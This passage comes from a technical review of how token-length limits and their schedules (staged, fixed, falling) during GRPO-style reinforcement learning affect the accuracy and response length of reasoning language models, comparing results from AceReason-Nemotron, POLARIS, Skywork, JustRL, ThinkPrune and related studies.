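Within 500 steps of the switch to a 16K-token limit, AceReason-Nemotron-7B's average training response grew from about 4,000 tokens to around 6,500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised the limit to 24K and 32K.

The gain is about two problems out of 30. The evaluation limit stayed at 32,768 tokens, so the gain did not come from allowing the model more tokens during the test. The switch also doubled the number of rollouts per prompt, which may have contributed.

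The new average was still below the old 8K limit. Responses may have become longer in general, or a minority may have become much longer. For example, if four fifths of responses had stayed at 4,000 tokens and the rest had reached 16,000, the average would have been 6,400.

Raising the limit may still help after accuracy on problems like those in training levels off. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics under different limits and tested them all at 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on problems like those in training stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on unfamiliar problems kept rising at higher limits.

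### Harder problems at 24K

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the choice of problems matters once the limit is high. They had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each training problem 16 times, then ran the 24K stage on four sets of problems:

| Training problems | Number | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before the 24K stage | – | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| Full set | 49,000 | 63.3% | 51.1% |
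| Solved at most 14 times | 10,000 | 64.4% | 50.8% |
| Solved at most 10 times | 4,600 | 65.3% | 51.9% |
| Solved at most 6 times | 2,200 | 65.9% | 52.5% |

Training on the 2,200 hardest problems produced the best model, probably because the full set contained so many problems that the model already solved every time, and such problems give GRPO no signal. The 24K stage added 3.7 points on AIME 2024 with the hard set but only 1.1 with the full set, so most of the gain at this stage depended on the choice of problems as well as the limit. However, the 2.6-point difference between the two sets is less than one AIME problem.

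A set of problems can also be too hard. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on DeepScaleR's 40,000 problems. Removing the problems that the model solved in all 8 attempts improved training, but removing those it solved more than 4 times hindered it. Many of the remaining problems had no correct attempts, so they gave no signal either. NVIDIA's hard set may have worked better because the team had already trained its model in two stages and had discarded problems that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve.

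### GRPO's length bias

Some growth in length comes from GRPO's division by response length, which weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong responses. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1.29, each token gets −0.00032 when the response is 4,000 tokens long, but only −0.00008 when it is 16,000 tokens long.

Raising the limit allows more of this dilution. A response's penalty can be spread over at most about 8,000 tokens at an 8K limit, and over twice as many at 16K.

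Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dividing by a constant instead, such as the length limit. Their method, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by the standard deviation. In their test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses under ordinary GRPO kept growing after the reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed similar. They also found the division by response length in five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization, although that method's formula does not include it.

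The token-level loss in *DAPO* is a similar fix. If L_i is the length of response i and u_it is the contribution of its token t, already multiplied by the advantage, the two averages are:

- Original GRPO: (1/G) × Σ_i [(1/L_i) × Σ_t u_it]
- Token-level loss: (1/Σ_i L_i) × Σ_i Σ_t u_it

Token-level loss gives every token in the group the same weight, so repetition in a long wrong answer gets the full penalty. In DAPO's experiments, it raised AIME 2024 accuracy only from 41% to 42%, but made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

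The token-level loss can lengthen responses instead of shortening them, because it also gives full weight to long correct answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it consistently lengthened responses without necessarily improving accuracy. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added it to a training recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average response on AIME 2024 grew from 5,151 tokens to 6,334, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%.

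### Telling useful growth from filler

AceReason-Nemotron used the token-level loss and no length penalty, so the division by response length cannot explain its growth at 16K. Accuracy and length rose together, which suggests that at least some of the added text was useful. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found a similar relationship in competitive programming, where accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the average response length doubled. But accuracy and length both increase during training, so this relationship doesn't show that the extra length caused the improvement.

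In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ordinary GRPO. Correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong ones became much longer after an initial decline in length. When they trained only on correct answers, length stayed roughly flat. They conclude that people often mistake the effects of the length bias for better reasoning.

Their accuracy results complicate this conclusion. The model trained only on correct answers scored 54% on Countdown, compared with 71% for GRPO. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to have helped, even though it made responses longer. For a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, training only on correct answers scored higher, at 44% compared with 38%.

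Setlur and colleagues found that wrong answers drove growth in response length even with the token-level loss, so the length bias is not the only cause. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead attributes growth under proximal policy optimization to the training loss, which fell as responses lengthened, though that correlation alone does not establish the cause.

### Longer answers to easy problems

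Training on hard problems also makes answers to easy problems longer. In January 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a model already solved on every attempt when training began. These problems produced no update under GRPO, yet the model's answers to them kept growing in both the training and test sets.

Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems, with a larger increase on the hard ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues think the model learns to hesitate and check on hard problems, then does the same on easy ones, where it is unnecessary, because the same weights produce the answers to both. GRPO's length bias may also have contributed.

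A short limit partly counteracts this drift by penalizing overlong rollouts on easy problems, and raising the limit weakens this effect. Removing easy problems from later stages, as NVIDIA did, would not stop the drift, because the hard problems cause it.

To reduce it, Wu, Chen and colleagues cut off unusually long responses, but only when every rollout for a problem was correct. The cutoff was the group's mean length plus three standard deviations. This affected fewer than 0.5% of responses, but it had a large effect on length:

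| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AMC accuracy | AMC tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cutoff | 52.2% | 5,151 | 80.6% | 3,140 |
| Without it | 51.5% | 6,879 | 81.3% | 4,851 |

The extra 1,700 tokens per response made almost no difference to accuracy, so most of them were probably filler.

### Limits that persist after training

A model may also score higher when the token limit at evaluation is raised above its training limit, which *Reasoning Cache* (2026) calls extrapolation. Setlur and colleagues found little extrapolation in open reasoning models, which gained almost nothing on AIME 2025 when the evaluation limit rose from 16K to 32K.

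Training under a short limit can even remove a model's existing ability to benefit from more tokens. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8K limit, which would cut off 95% of its original responses on AIME. The table gives accuracy on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025:

| Training at 8K | Tested at 8K | Tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
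| GRPO with zero reward for truncated responses | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| GRPO with overlong filtering | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Dr. GRPO's length averaging | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for departing from the starting model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| GRPO on easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |

Ordinary GRPO made the model far better at 8K but 22 points worse at 64K. The model had learned to write short responses and kept doing so when the limit was raised. Changing the length averaging did not help, and filtering helped only slightly. Using easier problems and strongly penalizing departures from the starting model preserved more accuracy at 64K but gave smaller gains at 8K.

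Two other models showed the same pattern. A version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4K limit was no more accurate on AIME at 64K when it was made to continue after it tried to stop, so stopping too early did not fully explain the problem.

The loss was much smaller on programming. At 64K, the 8K-trained model scored only one point below the starting model on LiveCodeBench, and its responses averaged 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300. But the starting model failed to finish 45% of its responses even at 64K, so shorter responses had an advantage.

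Zavidnyi and colleagues did not raise the limit during training, so it is unknown whether a second stage would restore the lost accuracy. AceReason-Nemotron improved quickly after its limit rose, but an 8K limit was probably less restrictive for its starting model than for Qwen3.5-4B.

### DeepCoder at 64K

DeepCoder-14B is a clearer case of gains beyond the training limit. Its developers trained it on programming problems at 16K and then 32K, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 54% to 58%. Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* gives these scores at different evaluation limits:

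| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 45.6% | 57.9% | 60.6% |

DeepCoder gained 2.7 points when the limit was raised from 32K to 64K, while the starting model gained nothing. At 16K, DeepCoder did worse than the starting model because more of its responses were cut off. A developer who tested only at 16K would have concluded that training had made the model worse.

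Agentica credits overlong filtering for the gain at 64K. *Budget Internalization* found only a small benefit from filtering, which gives this explanation limited support. DeepCoder's limits were also much less restrictive, which may matter more than the filtering.

### POLARIS and position encodings

Raising the limit gives a model little practice at long reasoning if few of its responses use the extra room. POLARIS-4B trained with limits of up to 52K tokens, but fewer than 10% of its responses reached that length. When An and colleagues tested the trained model on 60 AIME problems with 32 attempts each, responses longer than 32K tokens were correct only 26% of the time. They recommend starting at the full limit when computing resources allow.

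Long responses tend to come from hard problems, so some of their low accuracy is expected. But the underlying Qwen3-4B model was pretrained with a 32K context length, so it may also have handled later positions badly. The model encodes each token's position as a set of rotation angles. A method called Yarn rescales these angles so the model can handle longer text.

An and colleagues applied Yarn with a factor of 1.5 at test time, without further training. Accuracy on responses longer than 32K rose from 26% to more than 50%. Overall accuracy kept improving as the evaluation limit approached 96K, whereas without Yarn it levelled off after 64K. Position encodings therefore caused some of the apparent failure to reason at length, and raising the training limit had not fixed this.

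### Matching problem difficulty to the limit in e3

Setlur and colleagues designed e3 so that models would keep improving beyond the training limit, by raising problem difficulty and the length limit together. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems under several limits. The model trained at 4K did best when tested at 4K, but did not improve when the test limit rose from 8K to 32K. The model trained at 16K did worse at 16K than the one trained at 8K. They attribute this to noisier updates from long responses.

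With an 8K training limit, adding medium and hard problems to the easy ones made responses shorter. The model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 with a 32K evaluation limit, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. Training on hard problems under a short limit seems to make a model commit to an answer too soon.

For each set of problems, e3 therefore uses the smallest limit B that satisfies

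accuracy at 2B ≤ κ × accuracy at B

where κ is slightly above 1 and B is at least a reasonable minimum, such as the model's average response length. With κ = 1.2, suppose a model scores 30% at 4K, 40% at 8K and 44% at 16K. Doubling the limit from 4K multiplies accuracy by 1.33, which is too much, but doubling it from 8K multiplies it by only 1.10. The rule selects 8K.

In the final recipe, the model trained on easy problems with an 8K-token limit, then on medium and hard ones with a 16K limit. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and it kept improving as the evaluation limit increased, up to 32K. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, from 65.2% to 67.2%, so its average accuracy improved without a drop in the number of different problems it could solve.

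Setlur and colleagues tested the schedule more directly on Countdown, training on puzzles with three or four numbers at a limit of 256 tokens, then on puzzles with seven numbers at 1,024. Raising the limit and the difficulty together worked better than raising only one of them. AceReason-Nemotron partly followed this approach. It saved its hardest selection of problems for the 24K and 32K stages but trained on the full set at 8K.

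## Staged schedules compared with one fixed limit

A staged run can improve after every increase in its limit and still finish below a run that kept one long limit throughout. To find out which schedule works better, researchers have to train the same starting model both ways. The table lists five comparisons that come close to this. Four are from teams whose recipes appeared earlier, and the fifth, on Qwen3-4B, is from the POLARIS project, as described in ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* (2025).

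| Starting model | Team or paper | Schedules compared | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | He and colleagues (Skywork) | 8K, 16K; or 16K throughout | Equal accuracy, but staging took less time |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Chen and colleagues (NVIDIA) | 8K, 16K, 24K; or 16K, 24K; or 24K throughout | 8K start |
| NVIDIA's own fine-tuned 7B model | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Starting at 8K; or starting at 16K | 8K start |
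| A small experimental model | The GLM-4.5 team | Rising in steps to 64K; or 64K throughout | 64K throughout |
| Qwen3-4B | ByteDance Seed | 24K, 40K; or 40K from the start | 40K from the start |

### Equal accuracy in less time

He et al. compared a run with a fixed 16K limit to one that began at 8K and moved to 16K at step 540. The other settings were the same, including 64 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt and the entropy control. Both runs levelled off near 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run caught up within about 500 steps of the switch and took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

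The test was too noisy to rule out a small difference in accuracy, because it averaged only 8 attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 1.8 points with 16 attempts. That implies about 2.5 points with 8 attempts, and about 3.6 points for the difference between two runs. *Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that scores for the same model varied by more than 3 points with 16 attempts or fewer. He and colleagues tested many checkpoints, so a large and lasting gap would have been visible, but a gap of one or two points might not have been.

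A 16K limit was also not especially long for this model, whose responses to AIME problems averaged about 12,500 tokens. Neither run went on to 24K or 32K, so the result provides little evidence about how an 8K stage affects a schedule that ends at either limit.

He et al. later dropped the 8K stage. Their first model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, spent 740 steps at 8K before moving to 16K and 32K. Skywork-OR1-7B and the 32-billion-parameter model began at 16K. The two 7-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on AIME 2024, 69.8% with the 8K stage and 70.2% without it. This is only weak evidence that the stage was unnecessary, because the later model was also trained with one update per batch instead of two and with more rollouts per prompt at 32K.

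### An advantage for starting at 8K

Chen and colleagues trained on the same full set of problems in all three runs and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 against processor hours. The run that began with a 16K limit led at first, but the run that began at 8K overtook it during its own 16K stage and stayed ahead. The run with a 24K limit throughout barely improved and took much longer.

Comparing runs by processor hours favours short limits, because steps that need less compute let a run take more of them in the same time. Plotted against processor hours, the Skywork runs would also favour staging until both had levelled off, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. However, faster steps would not explain a lead that persisted after both runs had stopped improving. If the comparison followed NVIDIA's usual recipe, which samples half as many rollouts per prompt at 8K, part of the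 saving in processor hours came from sampling fewer rollouts.

The poor result at 24K is surprising, since most of the starting model's responses would have fit within that limit. One possible reason is that the problems were too easy. In the staged schedule, the 24K stage gained far more from the hardest problems than from the full set.

Many problems can be uninformative when the token limit is high. He and colleagues gave the same starting model 16 attempts at each of their mathematics problems, with a limit of 32K tokens. It solved 32% of the problems every time and never solved another 21%, so fewer than half could produce an update. A short limit makes some of the always-solved problems informative again, but only about length.

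He et al. removed the always-solved and never-solved problems before training, and their fixed 16K run did as well as the staged one. Chen et al. left the always-solved problems in for this comparison, and their 24K run did badly. The choice of problems could therefore explain some of the conflict. A 24K run on the hard problems from the start would test this.

NVIDIA repeated the comparison with a stronger starting model, which scored 62.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for the earlier one. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that accuracy fell during the 8K stage and then recovered almost to its starting level, but runs that skipped this stage and started at 16K ended up worse. NVIDIA suggests that the stage helps the model move from imitating examples to reinforcement learning, and that more compact reasoning prepares it to use a higher limit later.

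The 8K stage also used easier problems, mostly ones that DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the 16K stage used a larger share of hard ones. Starting at 16K therefore skipped the easier problems as well as the short limit. In Setlur and colleagues' Countdown experiment, raising difficulty and the limit together worked better than raising either alone, which suggests that the change in problems could affect the comparison.

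### Losses that a longer limit did not repair

The GLM-4.5 paper reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a comparison using a smaller experimental model rather than GLM-4.5 itself. Fine-tuning had already taught this model to write responses of up to 64K tokens. In the early stages of the staged run, its responses became shorter and its accuracy dropped. The final 64K stage did not make up the loss, while the run that used 64K throughout kept improving and finished with higher accuracy. The paper suggests that the short stages made the model unlearn its ability to reason at length.

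The Qwen3-4B comparison followed the same pattern at lower limits. ByteDance Seed reports that accuracy fell sharply under a 24K limit, even though the limit truncated fewer than 15% of responses. Accuracy did not recover when the limit was raised to 40K, whereas training at 40K from the start improved it steadily. The same researchers found that short first limits worked well for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill models, so the result probably depends on the starting model and not just on one team's training setup.

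An and colleagues therefore recommend starting at the maximum response length that a model's developers suggest, if computing resources allow. They still raised POLARIS-4B's limit in stages, starting from 40K, in a run that took 10 days on 32 H800 processors, or about 7,700 processor hours. A schedule can rise in steps if it starts high enough that the model does not have to shorten its reasoning.

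### Attempts to reuse DeepScaleR's recipe

Two teams tried DeepScaleR's recipe on stronger models and got poor results. The recipe combines a short first limit with a set of problems, a sampling temperature and other settings, and any of these may have contributed. Even so, people often cite both cases as evidence against short first limits.

Wen and colleagues could not reproduce DeepScaleR's success with the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Chen and colleagues describe the trouble as a fall in accuracy at 8K, although the main text of *Light-R1* does not single out the length limit. After weeks of investigation, Wen and colleagues settled on a recipe with several changes:

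- They kept only problems that a smaller model solved in 25% to 62.5% of its attempts.
- They capped the extra reward for short correct answers, to stop responses from collapsing in length at the start.
- They restricted the size of policy updates in both directions, because occasional large ones had disrupted training.

With these changes, response length and reward rose together from the beginning. After 220 steps, accuracy had risen from 72.3% to 74.0% on AIME 2024 and from 58.9% to 60.2% on AIME 2025. A run with a second version of the dataset reached 75.0% on AIME 2024 and 65.0% on AIME 2025. Switching datasets therefore added 4.8 points on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning in the original run had added 1.3. Wen and colleagues also examined problems that the smaller model never solved and found that more than half had wrong answers or answers that the verifier could not check.

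NVIDIA later trained the same 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, starting with an 8K limit. By the end of the 24K stage, its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 76.6% on AIME 2024 and from 50.2% to 63.4% on AIME 2025. An 8K limit therefore does not prevent a model of this size from improving.

An and colleagues tried DeepScaleR's recipe on Qwen3 models and saw small gains or declines. Their other experiments suggest two causes besides the length limit. DeepScaleR's problems were too easy for stronger models. A 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, for example, soon earned an average reward above 0.7 on them. The usual sampling temperatures were also too low for Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy declined when they trained it at 0.6 or 1.0, and they settled on 1.4.

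He and colleagues found that the choice of training problems alone can make a run fail. They trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model once on DeepScaleR's problems and once on their own, with the same settings. On DeepScaleR's problems, accuracy rose slightly, then fell sharply after 300 steps and returned to its starting level. Their own problems gave better results. The length schedule is therefore only one of several possible reasons why a recipe might not transfer to a stronger model.

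### One 16K stage against nine stages

*JustRL* provides the best-known case for a fixed limit. He, Qu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model for 4,380 steps with the same settings throughout. Each step used 256 prompts with 8 rollouts each. The prompt and response together were limited to 16K tokens, with about 15K available for the response. They did not filter problems by difficulty, and their only special technique was the looser restriction on policy updates that DAPO also uses.

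The final JustRL model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which NVIDIA trained from the same starting model in nine stages. JustRL scored higher on seven of the nine benchmarks, and about a third of its total advantage came from the BRUMO 2025 contest.

ProRL-V2's limit, though, went from 8K to 16K and then back to 8K, and its recipe included length penalties and several other interventions, so it is not a good example of a limit that rises in stages. JustRL also used different problems. The result shows that a simple recipe with one limit can match a complicated one, but not what a plain 8K, 16K and 24K schedule would have achieved with JustRL's settings. He, Qu and colleagues say they lacked the resources for extensive controlled comparisons and could not isolate which parts of their recipe mattered.

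JustRL estimates that its training used half as much compute as ProRL-V2's. The estimate is the number of rollouts multiplied by the length limit, so it counts the most tokens the models could have written rather than the number they wrote. JustRL's responses averaged less than a third of the limit for most of the run. The estimate also assumes that ProRL-V2 discarded half of its rollouts as uninformative. If it discarded none, the two totals are about equal.

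DeepScaleR is a closer match for JustRL in some ways, because it used the same starting model and a simple rising schedule. It averaged 44.9% in the same evaluation, ten points lower. But it trained on about 2.4 million rollouts, while JustRL trained on about 9 million, so the longer run could explain much of the difference. (The *JustRL* paper puts DeepScaleR's token total at about a sixtieth of JustRL's, but the settings listed beside that figure give about a sixth.)

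It is also unclear from the hours reported for the two runs how much processor time a short first limit saves. DeepScaleR used about 1.6 processor hours per thousand rollouts. JustRL used about 1.3, running for about 15 days on 32 A800 processors, which are similar to DeepScaleR's A100s. Differences in software and in the problems used for training may explain the gap. Still, JustRL's responses became much shorter early in the run without an 8K stage. Once a model writes short responses, a lower limit mainly saves time on the few rollouts that run long.

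JustRL's recipe also worked on a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenMath-Nemotron, with the same settings. That model averaged 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for QuestA, which kept a fixed 32K limit and gave the model partial solutions as hints. This result supports the claim that the recipe is robust, but it is not evidence for or against staged limits.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (October 2026) suggests that a short limit does less harm when the reward is less strict. The model must solve three problems in one response of at most 8,000 tokens. Each correct answer completed before the cut-off earns a third of the accuracy reward, so a truncated response can still earn part of that reward.

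The researchers' method used 82% fewer tokens per training step than ordinary GRPO at a 32K limit for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and 79% fewer for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the other training settings kept the same. They did not compare the accuracy of the two training methods. Relative to the starting models, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the larger one.

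An 8K limit shared by three problems is severe for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which averaged about 18,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem before training. After training, it still wrote about 14,500 tokens per problem, and its accuracy stayed at 83.3%. By contrast, Zavidnyi and colleagues found that ordinary training at 8K lowered Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score by 22 points when it was evaluated with a 64K limit. The all-or-nothing reward may therefore cause some of the damage that researchers attribute to short responses. The two studies used different models and training problems, so this explanation needs a direct test.

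Evidence from much larger models is weaker. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 shows that staging can work with a trillion parameters, but not how a single 128K limit would have performed. The model also started without long reasoning that a short first limit could have cut. In agent training, *Long-MDR* (2026) reports better results from gradually raising the turn limit than from fixing it at a high value.

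### Which explanations fit

The share of the starting model's responses that a first limit cuts off is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the limit will do lasting harm. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model recovered from an 8K limit that initially cut off about 40% of its responses, but Qwen3-4B did not recover from a 24K limit that cut off fewer than 15%.

Which responses the limit cuts off may matter more. If a strong model finishes easy problems well within the limit, its truncated responses come mostly from hard problems. Training would then discourage long reasoning on hard problems like those in AIME. This is a guess, because none of the teams broke down truncation by difficulty in these comparisons.

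**How the starting model learned to write.** The GLM-4.5 developers' explanation fits both cases of lasting damage, since both models already produced very long reasoning. But the R1-Distill models had also learned long reasoning through fine-tuning, and an 8K limit did them no lasting damage. Much of their reasoning may have been unnecessary, since the Skywork run cut the average response by more than half without losing accuracy.

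The POLARIS researchers got opposite results with R1-Distill and Qwen3, which is the best evidence that the starting model matters. The results don't show which property of the model is responsible, because Qwen3-4B differed from the R1-Distill models in its training, its initial accuracy and the sampling temperature it needed.

Model size does not separate the successes from the failures. A short first limit worked for R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters but failed for Qwen3-4B, whose size falls within that range.

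Some accuracy losses that look permanent might only be slow to reverse. AceReason-Nemotron-7B needed 1,000 to 2,000 steps at 8K to regain its original accuracy, while the full POLARIS-4B run lasted 700 steps with the same number of rollouts per step as AceReason-Nemotron-7B. If the failed Qwen3-4B runs were about as long as the POLARIS-4B run, they may have stopped before they could recover. Such a slow recovery would still count against using a short length limit in the first stage when the training budget is limited.

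Runs with a fixed limit also benefit from longer training. JustRL improved over more than 4,000 steps, whereas Skywork's comparison ran for about 1,000 steps with half as many rollouts per step. NVIDIA's 24K run might have looked better with more training, although its progress was so slow that this would have taken a lot of compute.

Staging might help by limiting entropy collapse, in which a model's responses become less varied. *FastCuRL* reports that suitable changes in the limit reduce this collapse. In the Skywork comparison, both runs automatically adjusted a bonus for varied output whenever entropy fell below a target, and staging did not improve final accuracy. This result is consistent with part of staging's benefit coming from maintaining entropy. But NVIDIA's runs also prevented collapse, by making one update per batch, and starting with an 8K limit still gave better results.

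Settings that affect entropy can change scores as much as the choice of schedule can. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the same 16K stage produced 64.6% on AIME 2024 with a sampling temperature of 0.6 and 67.6% with 0.85. On AIME 2025 the difference was 4.4 points. If a temperature suits one schedule better than another, it could determine which schedule scores higher. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train both staged and fixed runs at several temperatures.

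Whether runs are compared at equal steps or equal compute explains some of the difference between the Skywork and NVIDIA results, because a staged run that matches a fixed-limit run after the same number of steps has taken fewer hours. This choice cannot explain the GLM-4.5 or Qwen3-4B results. Short stages use less compute per step, so matching compute would have given those staged runs more steps, but they had stopped recovering even at the higher limit.

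The existing comparisons therefore rule out model size and the truncation rate as complete explanations. They cannot separate the effect of the starting model's training from the effects of its accuracy, the choice of problems or the sampling temperature. An experiment could separate them by training an R1-Distill model and a Qwen3 model under both schedules for well over 1,000 steps, with problems and temperatures suited to each model.

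### Choosing a first limit

For an R1-Distill model, starting with a limit of 8K is a reasonable way to save computing time. Starting at 16K is more cautious and has also produced good models, including JustRL and the later Skywork models. For a model already trained extensively on long reasoning, such as Qwen3-4B, it is safer to start near the response length its developers recommend, even if only a small share of responses would exceed a lower limit.

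A developer can estimate the possible saving from a lower limit before training by sampling responses to the training problems at the intended temperature. If few responses exceed the lower limit, imposing it will save few tokens, though it may still shorten the wait for the slowest rollouts. Before running a trial, the developer should remove problems that the model always or never solves. Otherwise the trial may favour the short limit only because it makes easy problems informative again.

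The trial should give each schedule the same number of processor hours and test every checkpoint at the full evaluation limit. An early drop in accuracy at that limit is hard to interpret, because a few hundred steps are too few to tell a slow recovery like AceReason-Nemotron's from a lasting loss like Qwen3-4B's. A developer who cannot run another thousand steps to find out should return to the starting checkpoint and use the longer limit.

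## Schedules that lower or alternate the limit, and length penalties

Some developers lower the length limit during training instead of raising it, so that the model can first find a solution under a high limit and then learn to write it in fewer tokens. Starting with a low limit can prevent this by removing the training signal on harder problems.

Lowering the limit gradually can preserve a training signal. Suppose a model's correct solutions to a problem are 2,800 to 3,800 tokens long. Under a 2K limit, every rollout scores 0. Under a 3K limit, perhaps one rollout in eight finishes correctly, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. After enough of these updates, some correct solutions may fit within 2K.

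### ThinkPrune's successive limits

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with a limit of 4K tokens, then 3K, then 2K. Truncated responses scored 0, and the reward had no other length term. Unlike in most staged recipes, the prompt also stated the limit. After each round, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on older AIME problems.

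They compared this with a single round at one limit. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per response on four mathematics benchmarks, with an evaluation limit of 32K:

| Starting model | Before | 4K only | 2K only | 4K, 3K, 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 | 58.2%, 5,232 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 | 64.0%, 4,037 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
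| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 | 83.5%, 5,300 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

Gradual tightening worked better than going straight to 2K for the two small models. The R1-Distill model used 23% fewer tokens at slightly higher accuracy, and DeepScaleR gained 1.5 points at about the same length. QwQ-32B did not benefit. Three rounds may have given the models more training than one, so the gains may not have come from the gradual tightening.

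Accuracy fell more for stronger models and on harder problems. After the last round, accuracy on AIME 2024 was down 2.3 points for the R1-Distill model, 3.8 for DeepScaleR and 6.3 for QwQ-32B. Hou and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's AIME responses could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they were shorter than that.

Training with a low final limit shortened the models' reasoning, but they still wrote responses longer than that limit when allowed to. The R1-Distill model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME after training at 2K, nearly three times its last training limit.

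### A budget that shrinks during training

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, lowered a target length instead of a cut-off. At training step t the target was

B(t) = max(1, B₀ × γ^⌊t/T⌋)

where B₀ is the initial target, γ is the factor for each reduction and T is the number of steps between reductions. The main schedule started at 256 tokens and multiplied the target by about 0.7 every 150 steps, giving 256, 179, 125 and 87. The prompt told the model to use exactly that many tokens.

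The total reward was a weighted sum of rewards for correctness, formatting and length. For a response of ℓ tokens and a target of L, the length reward was a triangle:

- R_max × ℓ/L if ℓ ≤ L
- R_max × (2 − ℓ/L) if L < ℓ ≤ 2L
- 0 if ℓ > 2L

With a target of 87 tokens, a 40-token response earns 46% of the maximum reward and a 130-token response earns 51%. Wrong answers can earn this reward too.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this schedule and with a fixed target of 87 tokens. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and SVAMP and GSM+ are altered versions of such problems:

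| Training problems | Test | Fixed target of 87 | Target falling from 256 to 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 77.7% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | GSM+ | 62.8% | 67.6% |
| MATH500 | MATH500 | 38.8% | 43.4% |

On GSM8K, both models averaged just under 90 tokens, compared with 258 for the original model, which scored 83.6%. On MATH500, the falling target also gave shorter responses, 137 tokens compared with 179. MATH500 was both the training set and the test set, so those scores may partly reflect memorized answers, though this would affect both runs.

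Hammoud and colleagues then varied the schedule and the reward for the model trained on GSM8K. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Schedule | Length reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large reduction, halfway through | Triangular | 52.4% | 248 |
| Three reductions by a constant factor | Triangular | 57.9% | 135 |
| Seven reductions by a constant factor | Triangular | 57.9% | 115 |
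| About three equal reductions | Triangular | 60.0% | 140 |
| Three reductions by a constant factor | Flat | 55.0% | 94 |

The flat reward gives the maximum to any response up to the target, then falls as the triangular reward does. A 40-token response and an 87-token response therefore earn the same length reward, and the model ended up writing shorter responses. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points on average and by 6.6 on MATH500. The triangular reward avoided some of this loss by rewarding the model for using its whole budget, even on problems that need less.

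The single large reduction did badly even though it left half of the run at the final target. The shape of the reward may explain why the responses stayed long. Responses longer than twice the target earn no length reward, so when the target drops from 256 to 87 tokens, shortening a response from 250 tokens to 200 gains nothing. When the target drops by 30%, a response that matched the old target still earns 57% of the maximum, and every token removed raises the reward until the response reaches the new target. The model trained with one large reduction ended at 178 tokens on GSM8K, just above the 174 tokens below which responses start to earn the reward.

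A model that writes 258 tokens is in the same position at the start of training with a fixed 87-token target. If the fixed run used the same length reward, some of the falling target's advantage may come from always rewarding a slightly shorter response rather than from exploring long solutions first. The budgets were also tiny compared with those of reasoning models, so the results may not carry over to limits of 8K tokens or more.

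### FastCuRL's alternating limits

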